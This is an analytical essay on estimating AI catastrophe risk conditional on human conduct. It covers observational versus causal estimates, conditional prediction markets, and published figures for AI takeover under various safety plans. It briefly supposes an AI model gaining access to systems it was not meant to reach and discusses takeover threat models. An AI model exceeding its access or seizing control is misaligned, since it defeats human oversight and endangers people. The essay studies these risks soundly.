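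People who want to slow down AI development disagree about how much depends on China. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In November he wrote that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, a slowdown in the United States alone could use up the whole lead before providing the extra time he wants. He also favours controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres, which might lengthen the lead.

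In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that a year or two would not be nearly enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and so would probably require an international agreement. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough, although Amodei does not say so. If Alder and Birch stand for the two countries, this is a disagreement about the 22% risk when only one of them races. If that risk were only 12%, the other country could remove 15 of the 18.4 points by itself, instead of 5.

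An estimate for joint caution is worth publishing even while Trump refuses to slow down, because he and China's president, Xi Jinping, could together make it happen. But if Alder's managers used the 18.4 points to decide on their own pace, they would be relying on a decision that is Birch's to make.

Lifland's own plan treats a rival in all three ways. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. The case for pausing before a deal rests partly on the hope that the pause would make China more willing to agree to one, which the events of 2026 have not yet tested.

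## Is the risk "given a policy" the same as the risk "because of" it?

In the invented example so far, developers' conduct has been unrelated to how hard alignment is. In practice, people often adopt safety measures because something has gone wrong. Suppose a developer pauses training because one of its models has gained access to systems it was not meant to reach. The pause may well make a catastrophe less likely, but someone who hears only about the pause has good reason to worry more. Likewise, if governments mostly adopt strict rules after the danger has become apparent, news of a strict rule is evidence that the danger is serious, even when the rule helps.

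"The risk given strict rules" can therefore mean either the probability someone should assign to catastrophe after learning that strict rules exist, or the probability they should assign after introducing the rules themselves.

### Weighing the same risks in two ways

Both estimates average the risk under caution over the states of nature, but they use different weights. Someone who observes caution weighs each state s by its probability given that caution was adopted:

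P(catastrophe | caution) = Σ P(catastrophe | caution, s) × P(s | caution)

Someone who causes caution weighs each state by its prior probability, because imposing a rule does not change how hard alignment is:

P(catastrophe | do(caution)) = Σ P(catastrophe | caution, s) × P(s)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks a factor that someone has set from outside. In an influence diagram, we keep the arrow from alignment difficulty to developers' conduct when we only observe that conduct, and delete the arrow when we set the conduct ourselves. The second formula is correct only if the states cover everything that affects both the adoption of caution and the chance of catastrophe.

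Suppose developers are cautious 70% of the time when alignment is hard and 10% of the time when it is easy, perhaps because hard alignment produces accidents that frighten governments. Caution then coincides with hard alignment 28% of the time (0.4 × 0.7) and with easy alignment 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1). News of caution raises the chance that alignment is hard from 40% to 28/34, or 82%. News of racing lowers it to 12/66, or 18%. The observed risks are:

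- Caution: (6 × 1% + 28 × 20%) / 34 = 16.6%
- Racing: (54 × 5% + 12 × 60%) / 66 = 15.0%

| | Caution | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is hard, given the news | 82% | 18% |
| Risk for someone who observes it | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Risk for someone who causes it | 8.6% | 27% |

The observed risk is higher with caution (16.6%) than without it (15.0%), even though caution lowers the risk from 5% to 1% when alignment is easy and from 60% to 20% when it is hard. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A legislator who compared only the two observed risks would vote against a rule that removes more than two-thirds of the risk.

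The 16.6% is still the right figure for an insurer who learns that developers have become cautious. But it is a mistake to compare it with 15.0%, which describes a world where alignment is probably easy. To estimate what the risk would have been if developers had raced instead, the insurer should keep the 82% chance that alignment is hard. That risk is 50.3%, so caution has lowered it by about 34 percentage points.

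The same goes for legislators who have just seen an alarming accident. They should revise their probability that alignment is hard and use the revised figure for both choices. Their own vote gives them no further evidence, since they already know what persuaded them. The "prior" probability in the second formula is therefore the probability just before the decision, given all earlier evidence.

An overall estimate should use the observed risks. If caution is 34% likely, the estimate is 0.34 × 16.6% + 0.66 × 15.0% = 15.6%. A forecaster who applied the same weights to 8.6% and 27% would get 20.7%, which is too high because this calculation leaves out people's tendency to be cautious when caution matters most. The two calculations agreed in the earlier examples because conduct was independent of difficulty.

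A weaker link between danger and caution can make a policy's benefit look smaller without making the policy look harmful. If developers were cautious in only 30% of hard cases, and still in 10% of easy ones, the observed risks would be 13.7% with caution and 23.8% with racing, a gap of about 10 points instead of 18.4.

Observation can also make a policy look better than it is. The blogger Dynomight gives the example of vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself has a small benefit at most. Similarly, countries that adopt strict AI rules may have more capable regulators and better security, which would lower their risk even without the rules. An assessor cannot correct for this without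 knowing why the countries adopted the rules.

### Do conditional prediction markets measure effects?

The two meanings are easy to confuse in prediction markets. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a 40% chance. In a conditional market, the organiser cancels all trades and refunds traders unless a stated condition is met. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that decision-makers compare such markets, one for each option. He later called the use of this method in government "futarchy".

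*Conditional Markets*, a set of slides by Hanson from 2002, uses the decision whether to move US troops as one example. It compares the price of a bet on war if the troops move with the price if they stay. But a president may move troops because war already looks likely, in which case the first price would be higher even if the move deterred an attack. The slides list this potential problem as "decision selection bias".

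Critics have returned to the problem several times, including Anders_H in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) and Dynomight in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022). In a 2025 essay, Dynomight imagined markets on nuclear war conditional on Donald Trump sending the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of US and Russian forces fighting each other. They would also reason that a president who ordered a no-fly zone was probably willing to take other risks, and the price would combine both considerations.

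Promising to do whatever the prices recommend, so that nothing else influences the decision, doesn't solve this problem, as Dynomight showed with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. After a week of trading, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancels trades on the other coin. A trader who expects others to discover what kind of coin B is should pay more than 60 cents for it. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. If it always lands heads, the contract will pay $1. Coin B therefore gets the higher price, even though it is less likely than coin A to land heads.

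Dynomight also argued that no change to the payouts can solve the problem as long as some trades are cancelled. Traders get a refund whenever the condition fails, so they have no reason to consider what the policy would have done in those cases. Two traders who agree about the cases where the condition is met will pay the same price, even if they disagree about the other cases.

Bolton Bailey then actually ran the two-coin market and revealed the nature of coin B a day before trading closed. Until then, traders bid B far above A. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson agreed that such prices are badly biased, but he blamed new information that arrives after traders set prices and before someone decides. If no information arrives in that gap, the bias disappears. When the time of the decision is uncertain, he would open a new market just before each possible moment, with waiting as one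 of the options.

So8res, commenting on Dynomight's essay, made a different objection. A trader whose own bid pushes coin B into first place cannot treat the high price as evidence that someone else has examined the coin. Prices may therefore be wrong for options that look unlikely to win and still identify the best one. This defence works only if the prices determine the decision. If they do, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may profit by getting a worse option chosen, according to a result by Othman and Sandholm cited in *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026).

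Researchers also disagree about how often the bias matters. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson constructs a case where a company should dismiss its chief executive, but the conditional prices favour keeping them because the board knows more than the traders. He found little distortion in most of the other cases he drew, and calls the problem "rare overall". AI regulation seems likely to be one of the harder cases. A forecast made today about a law that might pass in three years leaves plenty of time for accidents and test results to influence lawmakers, which is the sequence Hanson warns against.

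### What forecasters expect after a warning shot

A "warning shot" is an AI incident that does serious harm and shows that worse could follow. It is evidence that AI is dangerous, which raises the estimated risk, but it may also frighten people into making AI safer, which would lower the risk. An estimate of the risk given a warning shot combines both effects.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts which future events would most change their estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, and wrote 75 questions based on the answers. One question described a warning shot in which AI systems deprive people of basic rights by 2030, for instance by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

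The experts put the chance of extinction at 17% on average. They thought extinction was more than twice as likely if this warning shot happened than if it didn't. This surprised a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* summary, because a warning shot might push governments to act strongly enough to reduce the risk overall.

The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. They also suggested that the experts may have thought this kind of incident was especially hard to recover from, or unlikely to provoke a useful response. The figures are also rough because different experts answered different questions, so McCaslin and colleagues calculated each figure by multiplying the group's 17% by the average relative change for that event.

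A related study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, gave the opposite result. Its participants, 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger, were asked about escalating warning shots, in which AI kills large numbers of people or does great damage. Those who were worried about AI, many of whom also took part in the other study, said such events would lower their estimates, mainly because they expected society to react. Both answers could be right, since an incident that kills people may provoke a stronger reaction than one that takes away their rights. With so few participants, the difference could also be due to chance.

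A government preparing for a warning shot needs two estimates of the risk after the same incident, one assuming a strong response and one assuming a weak response. McCaslin and colleagues came close to this with a question about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an "ineffectual response". Eight superforecasters gave it the highest score among the questions compared, 6.34% of the maximum, on a measure of how much they expected the answer to change their minds. But a forecast based on this question cannot separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of the poor response.

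A question about restrictions on computing power scored only 0.13%. The superforecasters may have thought restrictions unlikely or ineffective, or they may have expected them mainly in more dangerous worlds, so that the danger those restrictions signalled roughly cancelled out their benefit. In the invented example, learning of caution raises the overall estimate from 15.6% to only 16.6%, although caution removes 18.4 points of risk. A low score on this measure is therefore poor evidence that a policy would not work.

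### How to ask about the effect of a policy

Question writers can avoid some of this confusion by specifying how the policy comes about. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster convinced that mandates save lives might still predict more deaths with one, because governments are most likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying. The paper recommends asking what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately, with everything else unchanged, and comparing the answer with a forecast without the mandate. The timing matters because forecasters asked about a mandate a year later would have to consider every state the pandemic might be in by then.

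For AI, one could ask forecasters what the risk would be if Congress passed a particular licensing law today. But a law's origin may affect how well it works. A law passed after a frightening accident would probably have more public support than one that appeared overnight, and developers might obey it more readily. Forecasters who imagine a law with no history may therefore underestimate the effect of a real one.

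Nobody can check the answers to such questions either, because Congress will not pass the law today. Karger and colleagues proposed "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of a separate group. In a randomised experiment on questions with checkable answers, forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes. The researchers then used the method to rank 13 US government policies by their expected effect on COVID-19 deaths.

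Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, so it does not penalise an error that both groups share. Karger and colleagues reduce this danger by recruiting people with strong forecasting records, who expect one another to be accurate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) extends the method to policies for reducing existential risk. But nobody has a record of forecasting existential catastrophes. The experts and superforecasters in the warning-shot research also differed greatly in how worried they were, so the result could depend on which of them took part.

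Another remedy is to specify the relevant facts of nature as well as the policy. Forecasters would estimate the four risks in the invented table, and an assessor would weight them by the prior chances of easy and hard alignment. If the forecasters already assume that alignment is hard, the adoption of caution gives them no new evidence that it is.

Forecasters can still learn from the policy how hard the problem is, because "hard" covers a range of difficulty. Suppose half the hard cases are moderate, with a risk of 10% under caution and 40% under racing, and half are severe, with risks of 30% and 80%. The averages are still 20% and 60%. If developers are cautious in 50% of moderate cases and 90% of severe ones, the observed risks among hard cases are 22.9% with caution and 46.7% with racing. Caution then appears to lower the risk by 24 percentage points, when it actually lowers it by 40.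 Finer categories would shrink the error, but forecasters would have to estimate many more numbers, and there is no agreed test for telling moderate cases from severe ones.

Asking at the moment of decision avoids the need to list every relevant fact, because many of them are public by then. In *Mantic Monday* (January 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander suggested a way to get this benefit earlier. In his example, the United States has a 25% chance of striking oil before an election, which would add five points to growth and raise the Republicans' chance of winning from 50% to 90%. Growth would be three points higher under the Democrats whether or not there is oil. Conditional markets held before anyone knows about the oil would put the Democrats' advantage at only 1.4 points, because a Republican victory would be a sign of oil. Alexander therefore proposes betting today on what the conditional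 prices will be on the eve of the election, when everyone would know whether there was oil. The expected gap would then be the full three points.

In the invented example, forecasters could predict today what they will think just before lawmakers decide on caution. If everyone will know by then whether alignment is hard, the expected estimates are 8.6% and 27%. If only the lawmakers will know, perhaps from secret test results, the estimates remain at 16.6% and 15.0%. Hanson would let people with inside information trade, but this helps only if they take part. Bets on human extinction also have the problem that nobody would be left to collect the winnings.

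Randomising some decisions deals even with secret information, because a lottery's result does not depend on how hard alignment is. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* proposes choosing at random 0.1% of the time and counting bets only in those cases. The rest of the time, the decision-maker can use the prices freely and all bets are refunded. To keep traders interested, payouts must rise as the chance of a random choice falls. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes this for bets on whether scientific results will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. If each study has a 5% chance of being selected for a repeat, successful bets on the selected studies pay 20 times as much.

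According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), randomisation can also reward honest forecasting if every option has some chance of being chosen, whereas always choosing the option with the best forecast sometimes fails to. However, the decision-maker has to agree in advance to choose at random, and a US forecaster cannot make China's government do that.

Hanson's milder proposal in *Decision Selection Bias* is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead, since cancelling a planned change usually does less harm than imposing an unwanted one. The bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random, because ordinary rejections still reflect what the decision-makers know. Randomly rejecting AI safety rules could be dangerous, though. In the invented example, cancelling caution adds 18.4 points of risk on average, and more if lawmakers had planned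 the caution because alignment looked hard.

Regulators could more safely randomise smaller decisions, such as which new AI systems receive an extra month of outside testing, and then count the accidents that follow. This would show how testing affects accidents common enough to count, but forecasters would still have to judge what that implies for a catastrophe. Developers' reactions to one another would also complicate the comparison. If most of the benefit appears only when every company is cautious, as with Alder and Birch, a trial that slowed only one of them would miss it.

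## What do the conditional estimates published so far say?

Most published estimates of AI catastrophe come with no stated assumption about how people will act. A few researchers have estimated the risk separately for different courses of action, producing figures similar to the 8.6% and 27% in the invented example. Their assumptions vary widely, from a decade of cooperation between governments to a pair of safeguards against engineered epidemics, and they estimate the risk of different disasters.

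### Plans with more and less political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes five plans, each assuming that governments and AI companies are willing to do less about misalignment than under the previous plan.

| Plan | Who acts | What they have for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years and heavy investment |
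| B | The US government | A lead of one to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Plans C and D both end in a "handoff", when people let AI systems take over the work of making their successors safe. The aim is to make those systems trustworthy first.

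Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He still advises people to work mainly on Plans C and D, because he also considers how likely each plan is. An employee of an AI company can't arrange a treaty between the United States and China, but may be able to get more computing power for a safety team.

Governments that cooperate for ten years have probably seen something that frightened them, so the 68-point gap between Plans A and E may not equal the effect of bringing about Plan A.

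Plan C also assumes more than a head start. In the fuller version its proponents worked out in 2026, the leading company's managers are willing to make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but they lean towards going ahead and accepting a large risk. Competitors would overtake the company within one to twelve months. The plan also covers the case where the US government regulates as strictly as it can without falling behind China. Its proponents think a takeover is arguably the most likely result even with a responsible company in front.

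Greenblatt also helped write AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, and a supplement compares it with the alternatives. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the supplement's estimates, which Eli Lifland made assuming that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. The takeover risk below is 100% minus his estimate of the chance of avoiding takeover. The last column shows the range of odds given to each plan by five of the scenario's authors, including Lifland and Greenblatt.

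| Plan | What happens | Time available | Takeover risk | Great future | Odds of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A verified international slowdown, with open research | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US regulates its own companies and uses measures such as export controls | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
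| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety, without regulation | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

"Time available" is the time from the first automated coder to the first AI capable of a takeover. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human software engineers. Lifland gave no estimate for another plan, Plan S, which is an indefinite halt.

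The plan letters mean different things in the two sets. Greenblatt's Plan B gives the US government a lead but doesn't say that it sabotages anyone, and his Plan C covers both C and C+ in *AI 2040*. Greenblatt and Lifland both give a 75% risk, but Greenblatt gives it for a world with almost no safety effort, and Lifland for a race in which companies still make some.

Their estimates for an international slowdown are 7% and 28%. A third comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project and also worked on the scenario. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast with him, report that he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. Some of the spread may come from differences in what the estimates assume. Lifland assumes only that somebody attempts the plan, and he takes the median over better and worse attempts, while Greenblatt's Plan A already includes the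 ten years. An attempted slowdown may not be achieved, and this difference could account for many of the 21 points between their estimates. The rest would be disagreement about how hard alignment is, but the published figures don't separate the two.

Lifland's numbers also suggest how he thinks risk falls as effort rises. Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet its risk is 15 points lower, so he must think that what the leading company does with its time matters a great deal. Going from Plan C+ to Plan A adds four and a half years and lowers the risk by 27 points. He is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D.

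The odds and risks can be combined into an overall estimate. If we assume that one of the five plans goes ahead and rescale the odds to add up to 100%, Lifland's risks give an overall chance of takeover between 56% and 67%, depending on which values we pick from the authors' ranges. The authors' disagreement about politics therefore changes the overall figure by at most 11 points, while the choice of plan changes the risk by 47 points.

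### Business as usual and "pragmatic mitigations"

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about a much milder pair of conditions. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

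The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, but each rated only the ones they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democratic norms.

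They did this for each of two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for four of the highest-rated risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Reduction as a share of the first figure |
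|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident from AI systems that can, for instance, deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves. The rating for misalignment itself fell by eight percentage points to 9%. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five were still above 10% and none fell below 5%.

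These probabilities look high beside estimates of extinction because they cover much less severe outcomes, such as a $100 billion loss, which would be a bad year for insurers. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The 24 figures can't be added together because one disaster could count under several of the risks.

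Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second scenario to one sentence because they feared that details such as a percentage of GDP would anchor the experts on numbers that meant little to them. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different packages of policies. One may have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing law with inspectors. The 12% for dangerous capabilities averages over these packages, so a legislator who wanted to achieve it would not know what to enact. The researchers also did not ask the experts which measures would work.

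The higher risks fell by more percentage points. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, people may already be working on them, or a high number has further to fall. They can't tell which is right. Measuring each reduction as a share of the original figure partly accounts for the third reason, and by that measure competitive dynamics stands out among the four.

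But it is odd to rate competitive dynamics in this way. The survey defines it as competition in an AI "race" that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems. The mitigation scenario assumes that organisations and governments make an effective effort anyway, so they must already have overcome much of the pressure whose danger the experts are rating. If an assessor stipulates that Alder and Birch both take precautions, the remaining risk from their rivalry is bound to look small, but the assessor has learned nothing about how to get both companies to take them. Saeri and colleagues themselves argue that competition discourages developers from acting on their responsibilities, which is a reason to doubt that the mitigation scenario will come about. The same difficulty arises with governance failure, which the experts also rated as a risk.

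An assessor could avoid this by making race dynamics part of the condition. Experts would then rate dangerous capabilities with and without a stated set of precautions, both when rivals race and when they don't. That would take four scenarios instead of two, and the survey was already long.

There is also reason for caution about the falls, because the same people answered for both scenarios. They knew from the description of the second that somebody was making cost-effective efforts, so it would have been strange to give a higher number. The estimates fell for all 24 risks, which shows that the experts expect mitigation to help, but the size of the falls depends on what mitigation each of them had in mind.

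### Safeguards against a stated capability

A study of biological risk comes closer to what a policymaker needs. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, examined how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might change the chance of a human-caused epidemic. According to the organisers' summary, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters forecast the chance of such an epidemic causing more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*).

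The median expert gave these probabilities:

- With nothing specified: 0.3%
- If AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus: 1.25%
- If AI does that, but the safeguards are in place: 0.4%

The safeguards have two parts. AI companies keep the inner workings of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaking, or tricking a model into giving help it should refuse. Major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders for anything suspicious.

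On the median expert's figures, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that the AI capability adds. The comparison is unusually clean because it holds the capability fixed, so the presence of safeguards doesn't imply that AI has become better at biology. The conditions also specify who would have to act. But they combine several measures, so a US legislator who can require screening at home, but not in every major economy, can't tell how much that step alone would reduce the risk.

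The study's experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting lab experiments. Most participants did not expect this condition to be met before 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's o3 model had met it by April 2025.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, later surveyed 77 superforecasters, virologists and biosecurity experts about a slightly broader event, which also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Their median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier unconditional estimate, and had not risen towards the conditional estimate of 1.5%. The two surveys had different respondents, and the later group may have expected safeguards. AI matching virologists on a test may also have seemed more alarming as a hypothesis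 than after it had happened.

Parry and colleagues checked forecasts for one step in the chain against a randomised trial, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 12% would complete all three core tasks with only the internet and 27% with AI models as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median probability of an outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their median would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without.

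The forecasters in the first study expected AI to pass a written test years later than it did, while those in the second expected it to help beginners in a laboratory far more than it did. The second result is for models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

### If progress is as fast as possible, and if anyone builds it

The AI Futures Project also publishes forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities. These are dates rather than probabilities of catastrophe, but the forecasters still have to decide how to treat human choices such as government intervention. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Readers couldn't be sure whether the new date allowed for possible intervention or assumed a world without delays.

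In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead admit that they had been unclear about whether their forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Their supporting material implied that the forecasts did, but they had not thought much about it, and some of them had been assuming the opposite. They decided that all their forecasts from then on would assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, which they consider more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

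The simplest of their models shows where the condition enters. It starts from coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at a leading company. If the uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until an automated coder is

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median values are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, for automated coders. If companies slowed down, the doubling time would lengthen, and a doubling time of ten months, for example, would make the wait 42 months. The figures therefore give a rough idea of how long a slowdown would delay automated coders, but not of when they will arrive. Halstead, who thinks the group's full model is too confident, gives a 60% chance of an automated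 coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, on the same condition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone will die if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. This claim is conditional on only two human choices, whether somebody builds superintelligence and what kind of method they use. In their view, developers will at some point have an AI that could kill everyone if it tried, and the methods that keep it from trying must work the first time, because lessons from weaker systems may not carry over and nobody will be able to learn from a failure.

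The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional estimate very close to 100%. It does not include a probability that anyone will build superintelligence. A reader could accept it completely and still have a low overall estimate if they expected governments to ban superintelligence and enforce the ban. A 30% chance that somebody builds it with current methods would mean an overall risk of about 30%, plus any risk from scenarios in which nobody does. Reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone will certainly die leave out the condition that somebody builds it, just as some reports of Christiano's 50% estimate left out his assumption that AI development would proceed at a headlong pace.

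Yudkowsky and Soares think the choice that matters is whether to build superintelligence. They think more careful testing or a few months' delay would make little difference, so their curve of risk against effort is nearly flat, as in Anthropic's pessimistic scenarios. Their view conflicts with Lifland's estimate that even Plan D, a race at nearly full speed, has a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover. It conflicts less clearly with Greenblatt's estimate of a 7% takeover risk under Plan A, because after ten years of research developers might no longer be using techniques like today's.

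### How wording moved the answers in 2021

Some survey questions include a human choice without stating it as a condition. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Both asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, the first because humanity did not do enough technical safety research and the second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively.

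The same people answered both questions, so the ten-point difference didn't come from a change of panel. The first question counts only the catastrophes that more research would have prevented. Someone who believed that alignment was impossible could answer close to 0% to the first question and close to 100% to the second. Someone who expected researchers to find good methods and companies to ignore them would also give a lower answer to the first. Both questions seem to ask for the risk from misaligned AI, so a summary of the survey could report either median as that risk.

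### What the estimates have in common

None of this shows that the estimates are accurate. At most one of Lifland's five plans will go ahead in 2029, so nobody will find out what the others would have led to. If Plan A goes ahead and no takeover follows, that will be consistent with his 28%, Greenblatt's 7% and many other estimates. Training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic mean that the condition for the forecasts of automated coders has arguably already failed, so a late arrival would not prove those forecasters wrong. Only Parry and colleagues could compare forecasts with a controlled result, and most of their forecasters were fairly inaccurate.

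Agreement between the estimates is weak evidence too, because several come from the same small circle. Greenblatt, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2040* together. People who spend their careers trying to reduce a risk are also likely to believe it can be reduced. The experts in the Delphi study are a larger and more varied group, but some nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who answer surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

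| Source | Held fixed | Left open | Event and period | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Political will and company effort, from Plan A to Plan E | How hard alignment is | AI takeover; no end year | 7% (A); 75% (E) |
| Lifland, in Hamamoto | Which plan the US attempts from early 2029 | How well it goes; how hard alignment is | Misaligned takeover; no end year | 28% (A); 50% (B); 55% (C+); 60% (C); 75% (D) |
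| Saeri and colleagues | Existing practice, or "pragmatic" efforts | Which measures people take, and how well they work | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm by September 2030 | Dangerous capabilities: 21.5%, then 12%. Competitive dynamics: 16.6%, then 7% |
| Williams and colleagues | An AI capability, with or without safeguards | Whether anyone causes an outbreak | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 | 1.25% without; 0.4% with |
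| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | The fastest feasible progress | Technical obstacles | Arrival of an automated coder | Halstead: 60% by January 2030; 80% by January 2035 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Somebody builds superintelligence with something like current methods | Who builds it, and when | Everyone dies; no end year | Close to 100% |
| Bensinger's survey | No condition, but two descriptions of the cause | All human choices | A drastically worse future; no end year | Medians of 20% and 30% |

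The table shows how much these people think conduct matters. Where they compare two courses of action, they give the more careful one a much lower risk. The reduction is 91% between Greenblatt's Plans E and A, 63% between Lifland's Plans D and A, and 68% for the biological safeguards. For the four Delphi risks listed earlier, it is between 39% and 58%.

Greenblatt compares ten years of international effort with almost no effort, while the Delphi experts compared existing practice with some cost-effective improvements, so these percentages don't show that he has more faith in human choices than they do. The size of the reduction depends heavily on which scenarios are compared. In Lifland's figures, the reduction is only 20% between Plans D and C, where the leading company uses part of its lead on safety.

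## Should a developer put odds on its own future conduct?

A developer that assesses its own systems has to assume something about itself. Suppose a company has built a powerful model and protects it with safeguards, such as secure storage and constant monitoring. Over the next three years, the risk of catastrophe from the model is 1% if the company keeps the safeguards and 6% if it lets them lapse. The managers intend to keep them, so the company reports a risk of 1%. An outside assessor accepts both figures but gives the company only an 80% chance of keeping its safeguards throughout:

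0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%

The outsider's figure is twice the company's, although the two agree completely about the technology. The company's 1% is a sound conditional estimate that misleads only if the company presents it as the whole risk. The managers might reply that they choose whether to keep the safeguards, and that people decide their own actions rather than forecast them. Some philosophers have defended a very similar principle.

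### The argument against odds on one's own acts

Savage's scheme doesn't require probabilities for acts. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, went further and argued that a decision model must not assign probabilities to acts under the decision-maker's complete control. One of his reasons is that these probabilities don't affect the choice, because the decision-maker considers what each act would lead to and chooses the one they like best, however probable it was beforehand.

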